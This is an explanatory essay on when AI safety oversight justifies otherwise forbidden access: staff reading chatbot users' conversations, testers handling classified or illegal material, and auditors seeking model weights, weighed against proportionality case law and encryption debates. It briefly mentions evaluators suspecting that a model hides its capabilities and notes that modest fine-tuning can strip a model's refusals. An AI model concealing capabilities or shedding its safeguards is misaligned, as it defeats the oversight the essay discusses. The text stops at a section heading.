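# When safety oversight should justify access that is otherwise forbidden

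## The three kinds of access and the rules that forbid them

In AI oversight, exceptional access is access that a rule would otherwise forbid, given to an overseer for a stated safety purpose. The overseer can be a company's own reviewers, an outside auditor or a government body that checks an AI system or its use for safety. Overseers' requests include access to private conversations with chatbots, secret or illegal material for testing what a model can do, and model weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training. Different rules forbid each kind of access, and they protect different people.

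### Three cases

On 26 September 2026 a woman in Florida allegedly told Claude, Anthropic's AI chatbot, that she would "shoot up" the Lee County Sheriff's Office. A day later she wrote that she had a new gun. Citing the arrest report, Constantin (2026) writes in *‘You are never truly anonymous’* that Anthropic's automated monitoring flagged the messages, and that a human review team read them and reported them to the police. Deputies arrested her at home, and she faces a felony charge. According to the sheriff, she later said that she uses AI like a "diary".

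In this case the rules forbid access to the conversation. They protect the user and everyone else who types to a chatbot on the assumption that nobody else is reading. The rules come from privacy law and the company's contract with its customers, and both leave gaps. Anthropic's privacy policy allows the company to pass personal data to the police where it believes in good faith that this is "reasonably necessary" to prevent serious harm to people or property. Companies also read chats for reasons unrelated to safety. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) draws on leaked documents to describe people reading prompts that users sent to OpenAI's ChatGPT, some of them sensitive, to improve the company's models. That reading is not exceptional access because its purpose is not safety, though the user may not care much about the distinction.

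Classification is another barrier for testers. To judge whether a chatbot's answers about nuclear weapons are dangerous, testers need to know which facts are dangerous, and governments classify those facts. Anthropic concluded that a private company would struggle to make that judgement alone. Staff of the US National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency responsible for the country's nuclear weapons, therefore spent a year probing Claude in a secure environment. They then gave Anthropic a list of warning signs, written at a classification level that allowed them to share it.

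Some material is forbidden even to people with clearance. *Online Harms AI Audit* (Steel, Owen and Bridgman, 2026) tested four widely used chatbots in May and June 2026 against the harms named in a Canadian online safety bill. The chatbots ended up generating harmful content in full in 145 of 420 attempts, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's technical brief for the audit. The audit covered only six of the bill's seven categories. It left out child sexual abuse material "due to its legal status", so it gives no information on how the chatbots handle the category that the law treats most severely.

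Both kinds of material are restricted hazard material, which means that law or policy limits possessing or sharing them because they can cause grave harm. Secrecy law restricts the nuclear facts to protect the public, and export-control law can also forbid sharing weapons-related technical data with a foreign national. Criminal law restricts abuse images to protect the children they depict or would endanger, and good intentions are often no defence. According to PublicTechnology's *New laws aim to tackle AI-generated child abuse material* (2025), developers in Britain could face prosecution for creating such images even in a safety test, until Parliament moved to let ministers authorise testers. American companies run a similar risk, and exemptions in state law give no protection against federal law, according to Tech Policy Press' *How Congress Could Stifle the Onslaught of AI-Generated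 Child Sexual Abuse Material*.

Contracts can also forbid testing. As *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) explains, companies' usage policies generally prohibit inputs that draw out undesirable answers, including many that no law prohibits. An outside researcher has to enter such inputs to test a model, and doing so breaches the terms of service.

Auditors usually get little access to the models they test. Apollo Research, a firm that tests models for deceptive behaviour, and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can give substantial help with serious harm, such as weapons development or cyberattacks. Evaluators often have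 to run it by sending the model questions and reading its answers. An evaluator who suspects that the model can do more than its answers reveal may ask for the weights in order to look inside it, but trade secrecy and the developer's security policy forbid this. These rules mainly protect the company, because the weights are among its most valuable assets, but they also protect the public if the model could help someone build a weapon.

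The cases also differ in who can lift the prohibition. A company can generally waive its own trade secrecy by signing an agreement with an auditor, but it cannot declassify a nuclear secret or license itself to make abuse images. A user can consent to having a conversation read, but usually does so by accepting a privacy policy, and whether that is legally sufficient is disputed.

### How a conversation reaches a human reader

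Large AI companies usually screen conversations with software before any employee reads them. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes automated systems that scan what users write and how they behave. Some are classifiers, programs that sort text into categories as a spam filter does; others compare files with known illegal ones or look for blocked terms. When a system flags an account or a conversation, a trained employee reads it in context and looks for any pattern in the user's behaviour over time. This step, called human review, exists because a novelist and a would-be attacker may type the same sentence, and a classifier can flag it without detecting the intent behind it.

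The reviewer can dismiss the flag, find a breach of the rules or pass the case up for closer scrutiny. Users lose their accounts for a serious breach, but they can appeal. A small share of cases goes to a deeper investigation, in which staff assess the risk against structured criteria. If they find an imminent and credible risk of harm to others, OpenAI refers the case to the police.

OpenAI's threshold for referring users to the police has changed. In 2025, OpenAI wrote in *Helping people when they need it most* that it "may" refer cases involving an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others, and that it was not referring cases of self-harm. By April 2026, it said that it does notify the police, and its criteria had become flexible enough to cover a user who never mentions a target, a means or a time. OpenAI made over 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI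 made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*), but it gave no baseline for comparison. Without knowing how many conversations reviewers opened, an outsider cannot tell whether those referrals came from a narrow search or a very wide one.

Anthropic has published more about how it restricts staff access to conversations than about how staff decide to call the police. *Data retention practices for Covered Models* describes the special rules that apply to its most capable models for some business customers. The company keeps prompts and answers for 30 days, and by default no employee can read them. If automated systems flag a conversation, a small set of approved reviewers can get controlled access to it, and a log they cannot alter records each time they do. The consultant Brinsa (2026), in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, compared the Florida arrest with an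 earlier referral in San Francisco and found no published account of who decides to call the police, how fast or against what threshold. In the San Francisco case, Anthropic called the police on a Tuesday morning about messages from the previous Friday afternoon. The user said he had been joking, and as of early September he had not been arrested or charged.

### Weights, and why nobody can recall a copy

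A model's weights are numbers, stored in files, that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Anyone with these files, the code to run them and enough computing hardware can operate the model. Ordinary users of ChatGPT or Claude don't have access to the weights. They send text to the company's servers and get text back, so the company can log requests, filter answers, close an account or replace the model overnight.

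None of those controls work on a copy of the weights on somebody else's machine. Its holder can run the model unobserved and can also fine-tune it, which means training it further on a small set of new examples. A modest amount of fine-tuning can stop a model from refusing dangerous requests. The developer can't revoke leaked weights the way it could change a leaked password. Training a better model doesn't make the old copies less capable, and deleting them would require the cooperation of every holder, including those the developer doesn't know about. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, and the question of exceptional access doesn't arise for those models.

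Between a chat window and a copy of the files lies a range of arrangements, which evaluators usually divide into three levels:

| Level | What the overseer can see or do |
|---|---|
| Black-box access | Send inputs and read outputs, sometimes with the model's written-out reasoning |
| Grey-box access | See some internal signals, such as the probability the model assigns to each possible next word, or fine-tune the model through an interface |
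| White-box access | See the weights and the full internal workings |

Definitions of white-box access vary somewhat. Charnock and colleagues include fine-tuning, although an evaluator can fine-tune a model through an interface without seeing its weights. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) extends the term to training data and development documents. More important for the argument over auditors, an evaluator can run some white-box analyses without possessing a copy of the model, because the developer can keep the weights on its own servers and let the evaluator work on them from outside.

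### Who is looking

A company that reads its users' chats or inspects its own model already holds the chats and the model, so it creates no new copy and no outsider learns anything. But when it reads chats, a person sees text that only machines had processed before, and the company can then close the account or call the police. The company also has its own interests. In the San Francisco case, the alleged target was Anthropic's chief executive, so the company was assessing a threat against itself.

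Outside auditors start with no access, so every grant of access discloses information to them, and every copy made is another that could be stolen. They cannot arrest anyone or ban a user. Their value lies in their independence, but they need the company's permission to get access. They may also work for several rivals, and Charnock and colleagues note that an evaluator could unintentionally carry know-how from one developer to another.

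Unlike the other two, the state can compel disclosure, prosecute and imprison. It can also lawfully hold secrets that a company may not. In the nuclear tests, the agency had to keep its classified facts from Anthropic, and Anthropic had to keep its users' data from the agency, so they checked their warning system on invented conversations.

The American government gets much of its access for testing through agreements with developers. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, has completed more than 40 evaluations of AI models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, published in May 2026. Developers often give it versions whose safeguards they have reduced or removed. Sharing these versions with any outside tester raises security concerns, and when the tester is a government, there is also concern about what else it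 might do with what it learns.

The law on reading users' conversations depends on who is reading them. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution restricts searches by the government but not private ones, so a company's reviewer may read what a detective might need a warrant to see. However, courts can treat a private search as the government's own if officials encourage it or take part in it enough (de Mello Barreto, 2025, *Balancing Safety and Privacy*). Police can also seek conversations through legal process. OpenAI received 146 government requests for the content of conversations in the first half of 2026, according to its *Trust & transparency*. In the following three months it made over 200 referrals on its own initiative. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because a referral may include only a user's details, but the company's own decisions are clearly a major way that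 users come to the attention of the police.

### Standing permissions and one-off exceptions

Some access is granted as a single exception. For example, an officer tells a company that a life is in danger and asks for one person's data, and the company decides whether to disclose it based on the facts of that case. OpenAI's *Report on Government Requests for User Data* lists ten such emergency requests in the second half of 2025. OpenAI disclosed data in response to one of them.

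A standing permission authorises access in advance for a whole class of cases. American online services must report any child sexual abuse material they find to a national clearing house, although the law does not require them to look for it. OpenAI sent 126,597 such reports in the first half of 2026. Anthropic's 30-day retention rule is another example. The company says it retains data because some attacks can't be detected from a single request. An attacker may send hundreds of slight variations of one prompt, hoping that one gets through, and only somebody who can compare them will notice. Retention is the default, but Anthropic's *Covered Models* allows eligible customers to use some of these models without it for a limited time, and the company may withdraw the option.

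The two forms need different justifications. One can defend a single exception by pointing to the threat that prompted it. A standing permission also exposes people who have given no cause for suspicion, so its defenders have to show that it does enough good across all the cases it covers. Many arrangements mix the two forms. The US Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 requires banks to keep certain records available at all times, but the government needs legal process to see them. De Mello Barreto counts that limit among the reasons the Supreme Court upheld the law in 1974.

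### Four views, and the facts that divide them

Some hold that exceptional access must be necessary and proportionate, which means it must serve a legitimate aim, intrude no further than that aim requires, and bring benefits that outweigh the harm to whatever the rule protects. Others hold that some access should stay forbidden whatever the benefit. Defenders of company discretion would let the firms that run chatbots decide when to read conversations, within the terms their users have accepted. Those who favour access by right would entitle regulators and auditors to it, so that oversight does not depend on the consent of the company being examined.

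Some of this disagreement is about values, which no study will settle, but much of it is about facts. People disagree about whether the access prevents harm, since a reviewer who opens a flagged chat may find someone planning a shooting or someone writing privately about their life. They disagree about whether a smaller intrusion would work as well. An automated warning might replace the human reader, and access through an interface might replace a copy of the model's weights. Tech Coalition's *How Red Teaming Can Help Reduce Child Safety Risks in Generative AI* describes how testers already use lawful substitutes for illegal content. People also disagree about how often overseers misuse what they see or have it stolen.

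The answers matter differently to each camp. Any of the three could change the verdict of someone who applies the proportionality test. Someone who would forbid certain kinds of access regardless may be unmoved by proof that such access saves lives, but often relies on the claim that it will lead to abuse or theft. Company discretion is easier to defend if firms judge well when nobody checks them. The case for access by right depends on voluntary arrangements missing real dangers, and on auditors and regulators being able to protect what they receive.

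## The view that access must pass a test of necessity and proportionality

On this view, anyone who wants access that a rule forbids must justify it to the standard of a four-step proportionality test. The people the rule protects don't have to justify the rule. Courts in Europe, Canada and elsewhere apply the test when a government limits a right. Judges have often applied it to secret surveillance, the nearest precedent for an overseer who reads other people's conversations with a chatbot. Supporters like the test because it doesn't settle in advance which interest wins. An overseer can read a private conversation if the reason is strong enough, but can't see even a minor trade secret for a weak reason.

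### The four steps and where they come from

Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects private life and correspondence. Its second paragraph lets a public authority interfere only in accordance with the law, for one of several stated aims, and where "necessary in a democratic society". Article 52(1) of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights is similar, but adds that any limit must respect the essence of the right. Canada's constitution allows limits that the government can show to be "demonstrably justified", and the Canadian Supreme Court turned that phrase into a test in *R v Oakes* (1986). Under all three, the intrusion needs a legal basis clear enough for people to know when it might affect them. If it has one, the court applies the four steps.

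The aim must first be important enough to justify limiting a right at all. According to Department of Justice Canada's *Section 1*, a guide to the Canadian case law, it must also be specific and be the aim the government actually had when it acted. A government usually fails this step if it only wanted to save money or trouble. It also fails if it defends an old measure with a new purpose, which gives some protection against purpose creep, the use of access for ends other than the one that justified it.

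The next step is to check suitability, which means whether the measure helps to achieve the aim. Governments rarely fail this step, because Canadian courts ask only whether it is reasonable to suppose that the measure may help. *Oakes* was an exception, involving a law that presumed that people caught with illegal drugs meant to sell them unless they could prove otherwise. According to the Canadian legal magazine LawNow, the judges found it irrational to infer an intent to traffic from a very small quantity. In *Constitutional Rights and Proportionality*, Alexy gives a German example, a law that made falconers pass a shooting exam to get a licence.

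The third step is the necessity test, which a measure fails if a less intrusive one would achieve the aim as well. Germany once banned sweets made of puffed rice because shoppers might take them for chocolate. The Federal Constitutional Court struck down the ban because a label would have protected shoppers just as effectively. Canadian judges give the government some room by accepting a measure that falls within a range of reasonable options. But the government must show that no less intrusive measure would achieve the aim "in a real and substantial manner", and it should present evidence of why it rejected the alternatives.

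A measure that passes the earlier tests can still fail if it does more harm than good. The German magazine *Titanic* called a paraplegic reserve officer a "born murderer" and, in a later issue, a "cripple", and a lower court ordered it to pay him 12,000 marks. The Constitutional Court treated the damages as a serious burden on free expression. It found that "born murderer", in a satirical column full of such labels, did the officer moderate harm at most, so damages for that phrase were disproportionate. It let the award stand for "cripple", which it found seriously humiliating.

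Whoever wants to limit the right bears the burden of proof throughout. Canadian courts expect scientific evidence where it exists, but they may accept reason and logic instead where the evidence is inconclusive or nobody could produce it. This matters for AI because many of the dangers overseers cite have not happened yet.

### What courts have required of surveillance

In *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights examined how British intelligence agencies intercepted messages in bulk. The agencies tapped the cables most likely to carry foreign communications, searched the traffic with selectors such as email addresses, and let analysts read some of the results. In the Court's view, the intrusion increases at each stage. Storing a person's data already interferes with private life, even if only a computer can interpret it, and safeguards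 are most needed when an analyst examines the content. A chatbot company follows much the same process when it scans messages with software and passes some of them to a human reviewer.

The Court did not forbid bulk interception. It gave governments wide freedom to decide whether they need such a system and less freedom in how they run it. They must have what the Court called "end-to-end safeguards":

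- Officials assess necessity and proportionality at every stage.
- A body independent of the government approves the operation at the outset. It need not be a court, but it must know the purpose, the routes that the agency will tap and at least the categories of selectors.
- Before analysts search for an identifiable person, somebody else in the agency checks their reasons.
- An independent authority supervises the work as it goes on, and there is an independent review afterwards.
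- Anyone who suspects interception can complain to an independent body whose decisions bind the agency, even if nobody has told them that they were a target.

The British system fell short on several of these points. A minister approved the warrants. Applications did not list categories of selectors, and analysts could usually search for a particular person without prior approval, although they had to record why. The certificates that set out what analysts could read described the material in terms so general, such as "providing intelligence on terrorism", that they hardly restricted anyone. The judges found unanimously that bulk interception had violated Article 8. By 12 votes to 5, they found no violation in the rules for requesting intercepted material from foreign governments, according to ROL Platform's *UK violated human rights by bulk intercepting regime*.

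The EU's Court of Justice has been stricter about whether a state may collect everyone's data at all. Its cases concern traffic and location data, which record who contacted whom, when and from where, but not what they said. In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), it struck down an EU directive that made telecoms companies keep such data on all their customers. 5RB's *CJEU declares Data Retention Directive invalid* lists safeguards that the directive lacked, including firm criteria for how long to keep the data, protection against abuse and a guarantee that the data would be destroyed at the end. Two years later, in *Tele2 Sverige and Watson*, the court ruled that member states could not impose general retention through their own laws either.

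Several governments protested that they had lost a tool they needed for national security, which they considered their own business. The court rejected that argument in 2020, in *Privacy International*, and *La Quadrature du Net*, but it also said what they could do. Its press release, *The Court of Justice confirms that EU law precludes national legislation* (2020), sets out the results:

| Measure | Ruling | Conditions |
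|---|---|---|
| Keeping everyone's traffic and location data as a routine precaution | Barred | |
| Sending everyone's traffic and location data to security agencies | Barred | |
| Keeping everyone's data during a serious threat to national security | Allowed | The threat is genuine and present or foreseeable; a time limit, which the state may extend; binding review by a court or independent body |
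| Keeping data on certain groups or areas | Allowed | Objective, non-discriminatory criteria; a time limit |
| Keeping everyone's IP addresses | Allowed | No longer than strictly necessary |
| Keeping records of users' civil identity | Allowed | No time limit required |
| Collecting a person's data in real time | Allowed | A valid reason to suspect involvement in terrorism; prior review by a court or independent body |

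The court objected to general retention because it covers people whose conduct has no link to the danger. A measure that reveals more about people requires a closer link between their conduct and the danger.

That line may soon move, because on 3 September 2026 Maciej Szpunar, an Advocate General who advises the court, proposed letting states keep everyone's traffic and location data for a wider set of purposes. States would have to store the categories of data separately enough that nobody could combine them into a picture of someone's life. Belgium's law fails even this test, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Retention of electronic communications data* (2026), because it doesn't require such separation and leaves too much to the companies. Berthélémy and Lund (2026), in *Advocate General rolls out the red carpet for Commission’s mass data retention*, attack the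 proposal on behalf of two digital-rights groups. They also note that Belgium's "targeted" retention by area covers almost the whole country, so a measure can meet the court's condition in name only. If the judges follow Szpunar, a company could argue by analogy that careful engineering makes its own scanning less intrusive.

### Alexy's arithmetic of balancing

A judge who reaches the last step must compare unlike things, such as one person's privacy and the public's safety. The German legal philosopher Robert Alexy holds that this can be done rationally. In *On Balancing and Subsumption*, Alexy (2003) starts from a rule he calls the Law of Balancing: the more a decision harms one principle, the more important it must be to satisfy the other. Under a second law, the more serious the interference with a right, the more certain the factual premises behind it must be.

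His weight formula puts both laws together:

W(i,j) = (I(i) × W(i) × R(i)) ÷ (I(j) × W(j) × R(j))

Here *i* is the right at stake and *j* is the aim that competes with it. *I* is how badly the right would suffer if the measure went ahead, or how badly the aim would suffer if it didn't. Alexy grades this as light (1), moderate (2) or serious (4). *W* on the right-hand side is a principle's abstract weight, its importance apart from the case. Life, for example, has a greater abstract weight than the general freedom to do as one likes. *R* is the reliability of the factual assumptions, which is 1 if they are certain, ½ if plausible and ¼ if merely not evidently false. The right prevails if the result is above 1, and the aim prevails if it is below 1. At exactly 1 there is a stalemate, and the legislature may choose.

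Alexy applies the formula to a German judgment that upheld the ban on cannabis. He treats the abstract weights as equal, so they cancel out. The ban certainly restricted liberty, so *R* for liberty is 1. The court thought it only plausible that the ban protected public health, so *R* for health is ½. If the threat to health was serious and the loss of liberty moderate, the formula gives (2 × 1) ÷ (4 × ½) = 1, so the legislature could ban the drug or leave it legal. If the loss of liberty had been serious, the result would have been 2 and the ban would have been struck down.

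Nobody measures these quantities. Each number stands for a claim, such as "this intrusion is serious", that somebody has to defend with arguments. Two people can put different numbers into the same formula, but using it forces them to say where they differ.

### A request to read every conversation about pathogens

Suppose a company wants its staff to read every chatbot conversation that mentions a pathogen, in order to stop anyone from making a biological weapon. That aim easily passes, provided the company states it that narrowly, because "safety" would be too vague. If the company also meant to use the conversations to improve its products, it would have to justify that separately.

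The request probably passes the suitability test as well. Most of these conversations will come from students, nurses and parents of children with food poisoning, but a few may be dangerous, and a reader could spot some of those. A careful attacker will avoid naming the organism, which lowers the benefit without removing it. The outcome would change if the company banned users, or reported them to the police, merely for mentioning a pathogen. It would then be inferring criminal intent from a fact that fits thousands of innocent people, which is the kind of inference that failed in *Oakes*.

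The request is hard to justify as necessary. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a million conversations a month mention a pathogen and ten of them come from people who intend harm. Staff would read 999,990 harmless conversations to find the ten. If software searched instead for requests for help with growing, altering or spreading a dangerous organism, and flagged 2,000 conversations, including nine of the ten, staff would read 99.8% fewer conversations and miss one case.

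Whether that defeats the original request depends on how strictly one reads the step. The Canadian courts don't require a gentler measure to be exactly as effective, and a filter that catches nine cases in ten arguably achieves the aim in a real and substantial manner, so on their reading the request fails here. A company could argue for a stricter reading, on which the gentler measure must achieve its aim "as well", and the software isn't quite as effective. The request would then go on to the last step, where the company has to justify access to 998,000 extra conversations by the one extra case it would find.

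In reality it wouldn't know these numbers, and its claim that the extra reading would stop an attack might be no more reliable than "not evidently false". The intrusion can be rated serious, because people tell chatbots about their illnesses and fears. With equal abstract weights, Alexy's formula gives (4 × 1) ÷ (4 × ¼) = 4, which clearly favours privacy.

A narrower request could pass. Staff would read only what the software flags, and they would see the relevant passage before the user's name. If the intrusion is now moderate and the benefit plausible, the result is (2 × 1) ÷ (4 × ½) = 1, a stalemate, in which the company may go ahead but doesn't have to. *Big Brother Watch* suggests further conditions. Someone independent would approve the categories that the software looks for, a second person would check the reasons before staff searched a particular user's history, and the permission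 would expire unless the company could show results. The company would also have to say how many false alarms it will tolerate. The Council of the European Union's *Opinion of the Legal Service* (2023) raises the concern that the EU's plan to scan private messages for child abuse left that open.

OpenAI and Anthropic already use software to select conversations before staff read them, which is closer to the narrower request. The harder questions are how broadly the software selects and who checks it.

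### Can anyone weigh privacy against safety?

Critics have long said that the last step only looks like reasoning. The philosopher Jürgen Habermas wrote that, without rational standards, judges weigh interests "arbitrarily or unreflectively". Others object that the interests are incommensurable, meaning that there is no common scale for comparing them, such as one that would show how many private conversations equal one prevented attack.

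Alexy replies that judges instead compare how much each interest matters under the constitution. People disagree about this, but they are answering the same question and can give reasons for their answers. He adds that a crude scale is enough. For example, nearly everyone can see that a health warning on a cigarette packet burdens tobacco companies lightly and that a ban on tobacco would burden them seriously.

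The reply works better for the grades than for the arithmetic. "Light", "moderate" and "serious" rank intrusions but don't fix the distances between them. If the grades had the values 1, 2 and 3 and the rest of the formula stayed the same, the cannabis ban would score 2 ÷ 1.5, or about 1.33, and would be unconstitutional. Alexy doubles the value at each grade because he thinks rights gain more and more strength as an intrusion deepens. That supports a steep scale but doesn't show that the values should be exactly 1, 2 and 4. His numbers are best taken as an illustration, which is how he describes them.

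Other defenders don't rely on the formula. *Alexy and the German Model of Proportionality* argues that Alexy's theory only partly describes the German court's practice, so an attack on the theory doesn't automatically damage the test. Möller, in *Proportionality*, warns that critics may be attacking a straw man when they mistake an unattractive feature of one version for the principle itself. Canada's record supports these defenders. By the end of 2024, only one case in its Supreme Court had passed every other step and failed on balance alone, so judges there have seldom needed pure weighing to strike down a law. Most of the problems with the pathogen request also arise before anyone has to decide how much weight to give privacy.

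### Deference to claims of security

A test of necessity and proportionality restrains nobody if judges accept whatever the authorities tell them. In *Big Brother Watch*, the Court left the decision to run bulk interception largely to governments. It accepted the British government's argument that an agency can't list every selector in advance. It also held that broad grounds for interception may be lawful if other safeguards make up for them. A sceptic will say that the judges stopped asking whether the state should intercept communications in bulk and checked only whether it had followed the right procedures.

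The same judges nonetheless found against Britain unanimously, and the EU court has repeatedly forbidden practices that governments called essential. Rojszczak, in *National Security and Retention of Telecommunications Data*, stresses that a state can't escape review just by invoking national security. Some critics even make the opposite complaint, that the test gives judges too much power. *Limited Review in Balancing Fundamental Rights* recounts the German jurist Ernst-Wolfgang Böckenförde's argument that proportionality turns constitutional judges into "judge-kings" who take decisions away from parliament.

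Getting states to obey these rulings is difficult. Rojszczak criticises how France's highest administrative court applied the 2020 ruling, and Belgium is defending its third data-retention law after losing two. In Hungary, the security services can label a foreigner a threat without telling that person, or even the immigration authority, why. In *Bukla (C-26/25)*, Matevžič (2026) describes seven years of work against this system by the Hungarian Helsinki Committee, a human rights group. The EU court held in 2013 that states may restrict the right to an effective remedy only as far as strictly necessary, and it still had to reinforce the point in 2026. Hungary argued that judges could see the secret files, but, as Matevžič objects, that doesn't enable the person concerned to challenge the allegations.

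A chatbot user whose conversation has been flagged is in a similar position, and may never learn that anyone read it. On this record, courts are fairly good at spotting missing safeguards but much less willing to say that a security programme isn't needed, so an overseer with orderly procedures and a weak case for needing access might well pass the test.

### Small chances of catastrophe

AI overseers often justify access by pointing to disasters that are very unlikely but very large. A one-in-a-million chance of a pandemic that kills a billion people amounts to a thousand deaths on average. If reading everyone's conversations cut that chance by a tenth, it would save a hundred lives on average, which would seem to outweigh most privacy complaints. If someone disputes the figure, the overseer can posit a worse pandemic. Because the stakes have no upper limit, this reasoning can justify almost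 any intrusion.

Alexy's second law somewhat limits what a speculative catastrophe can justify, because it requires reliable premises for a grave interference. On his simple scale, a catastrophe scores at most 4, and if the danger is only "not evidently false", its weight falls to 1. With equal abstract weights, that is enough to offset a light intrusion and no more. But the result depends on the scale, and Alexy also describes a finer one with nine grades from 1 to 256. On that scale, the same speculative catastrophe weighs 64, which is enough to offset an intrusion at the lower end of "serious". Making the scale of reliability finer too could restore the balance, which Alexy permits but doesn't work out.

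A low probability is also different from poor evidence. If scientists established beyond doubt that a danger had a one-in-a-million chance of occurring, the premise would be fully reliable. The low probability would then have to enter the formula somewhere else, presumably by lowering the importance of the aim. Alexy's article gives no rule for doing that.

Defenders have better answers outside the formula. Suitability still rules out some requests, because a measure that wouldn't reduce the danger fails the test no matter how great the danger is. Necessity also helps, but less than it seems to, because the worse the disaster, the more it matters that a narrower measure might miss one case. The EU court requires the threat to be genuine and present or foreseeable, and it lets a judge check this. It also requires a time limit, but states may renew their orders while the threat lasts. It's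 hard to say when the danger from AI-assisted weapons will end, so temporary permission based on it could easily become permanent.

The argument can also be used against giving an overseer access. If a model is so dangerous that a small chance of missing a flaw justifies giving an auditor the weights, then a small chance that someone steals the auditor's copy is an equally strong reason not to. Anyone who appeals to unlikely catastrophes has to count both those that access might prevent and those it might cause. The decision then depends on which is more likely, and that has to be settled by evidence, however high the stakes are.

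### From states to companies and trade secrets

In most of these cases, a government wanted to limit a person's right. The test developed to restrain states, whose power nobody can opt out of. But people can stop using a company's chatbot, and human rights treaties and constitutions mostly don't bind companies directly. In the United States, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, the Bill of Rights has no general clause on limits like Canada's, as Department of Justice Canada notes.

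In Europe, ordinary legislation applies part of the test to companies. The General Data Protection Regulation requires a legal ground for handling personal data. One ground, the company's "legitimate interests", applies only if the handling is necessary and the person's own interests don't override the company's. These conditions are recognisably those of the test, but the company first judges for itself whether it meets them, and a regulator may never check. A stricter directive largely prohibits messaging services from scanning messages unless lawmakers grant an exemption. Barczentewicz, Bednarski and Czarnuch (2024), in *Prevention and combating CSA*, a legal opinion commissioned by the industry group DOT Europe, propose stronger safeguards for more intrusive measures. Some measures that use the content of messages would need quick approval from a public authority, and the most intrusive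 would need a judge's permission. A conversation with a chatbot involves only one person, so the directive may not apply to it, but graded safeguards like these could.

A company that adopts the test voluntarily needs published rules in place of a law, and Brinsa found no public account of how Anthropic decides to call the police. Such a company also lacks the shared constitution on which Alexy's answer to the incommensurability objection depends. Courts defer to legislatures partly because elected bodies are better placed to settle complicated conflicts between interests. The case for deferring to an unelected chatbot company is weaker, which is a reason to hold it to the test more strictly, even though it has less power over its users than a state has.

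When an auditor or a regulator asks for model weights, the rule against access protects the company. Most people would rank its commercial interest below the privacy of a conversation about an illness. The closest European cases concern company ownership. In 2022 the EU court objected to registers that let anyone look up a company's real owners, even though the registers were meant to fight money laundering, and in September 2026 it ruled on public access to shareholders' details. Allioui (2026), in *The interplay between corporate transparency and personal data protection*, asks whether the 2022 judgment was "an ode to business confidentiality". But those disputes were about giving the whole public access to personal data, whereas an auditor requests files that describe a model, for a small team that can promise secrecy.

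If a law compelled the company to hand over its weights, a court could apply the four steps as usual, and most of the argument would be about necessity, that is, whether the auditor needs a copy or could do the work on the company's own servers. Without such a law, the company can refuse a request that would pass every step without giving a reason.

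## The view that some access should stay forbidden whatever the benefit

The proportionality test is hard to apply to small chances of enormous disasters. Many security researchers and civil-liberties groups, and judges on some questions, conclude that it should not apply to certain kinds of access at all. They point out that requests arrive one at a time, and each may look reasonable when weighed against one person's privacy, but a few hundred together could leave nobody with any privacy. A fixed ban doesn't have to be justified again whenever somebody imagines a worse disaster.

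The clearest legal model for an absolute ban is the ban on torture. Police in Frankfurt had threatened a kidnapper with severe pain because they believed the boy he had taken was still alive. In *Gäfgen v. Germany* (2010), the European Court of Human Rights held that they had violated his rights, and that even the wish to save a child's life could not excuse it. The right to privacy isn't absolute, since Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights expressly allows necessary interference. Anyone who wants an absolute ban on some form of access therefore has to show how it differs from interference that can be justified. Supporters argue from engineering, law and human behaviour, and some of these arguments justify broader bans than others.

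### A way in for the police is a way in for others

The engineering argument grew out of disputes over end-to-end encryption. An ordinary messaging service can read each message as it passes through the service's servers. With end-to-end encryption, the sender's device scrambles the message and only the recipient's device holds the key to unscramble it. Knodel, Fábrega and colleagues (2024), in *How To Think About End-to-End Encryption and AI*, stress that nobody else may learn anything about the content, including whether it contains a particular word. Software breaks this rule even if it reports only that a message contains a banned image.

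Police forces and intelligence agencies have long asked for exceptional access to encrypted messages. In *Keys Under Doormats* (2015), Harold Abelson and fourteen other computer scientists set out what granting it would involve. Modern systems discard keys after use so that a thief who steals today's key can't read last year's messages. A system that must open old messages on request has to give up that protection. The access mechanism also adds complexity, and complex systems have more flaws. Whoever stores the keys or credentials that open everyone's messages becomes an extremely attractive target. Companies that operate worldwide would also have to decide which governments get access.

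Supporters of this view argue that vetting the overseer doesn't help, because the access itself is a weakness, even if no one ever uses it properly. A warrant restrains an honest police officer but doesn't stop a thief from exploiting the same access. They cite cases such as Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking campaign that reached the systems American telecoms companies use for wiretaps.

The argument is still a prediction about engineering. Abelson and colleagues argued that nobody had specified a safe design and that experience gave little reason to hope for one, but they did not prove that one is impossible. A ban that rests on this argument would lose its basis if someone produced a good design. In 2018 Ian Levy and Crispin Robinson, of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, suggested that a messaging company could silently add an investigator to a suspect's chat while leaving the encryption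 intact. Critics replied that users would no longer be able to trust the app to tell them who was in a conversation.

Another proposal is to search the phone before the message is encrypted. Apple announced such a system in 2021 to find known child abuse images among photos that users were uploading to its cloud storage, but later dropped it. *Bugs in Our Pockets* (2021), by Abelson and thirteen colleagues, argued that this client-side scanning leaves the encryption intact but defeats its purpose. Users can't check what is on the list of banned material, and a government could have other things added to it. *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026) summarises the paper as concluding that the technique amounts to bulk interception spread across every device. Levy and Robinson disagreed again in 2022, saying they had found no reason why client-side scanning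 couldn't be done safely in many situations.

### Rights with a core

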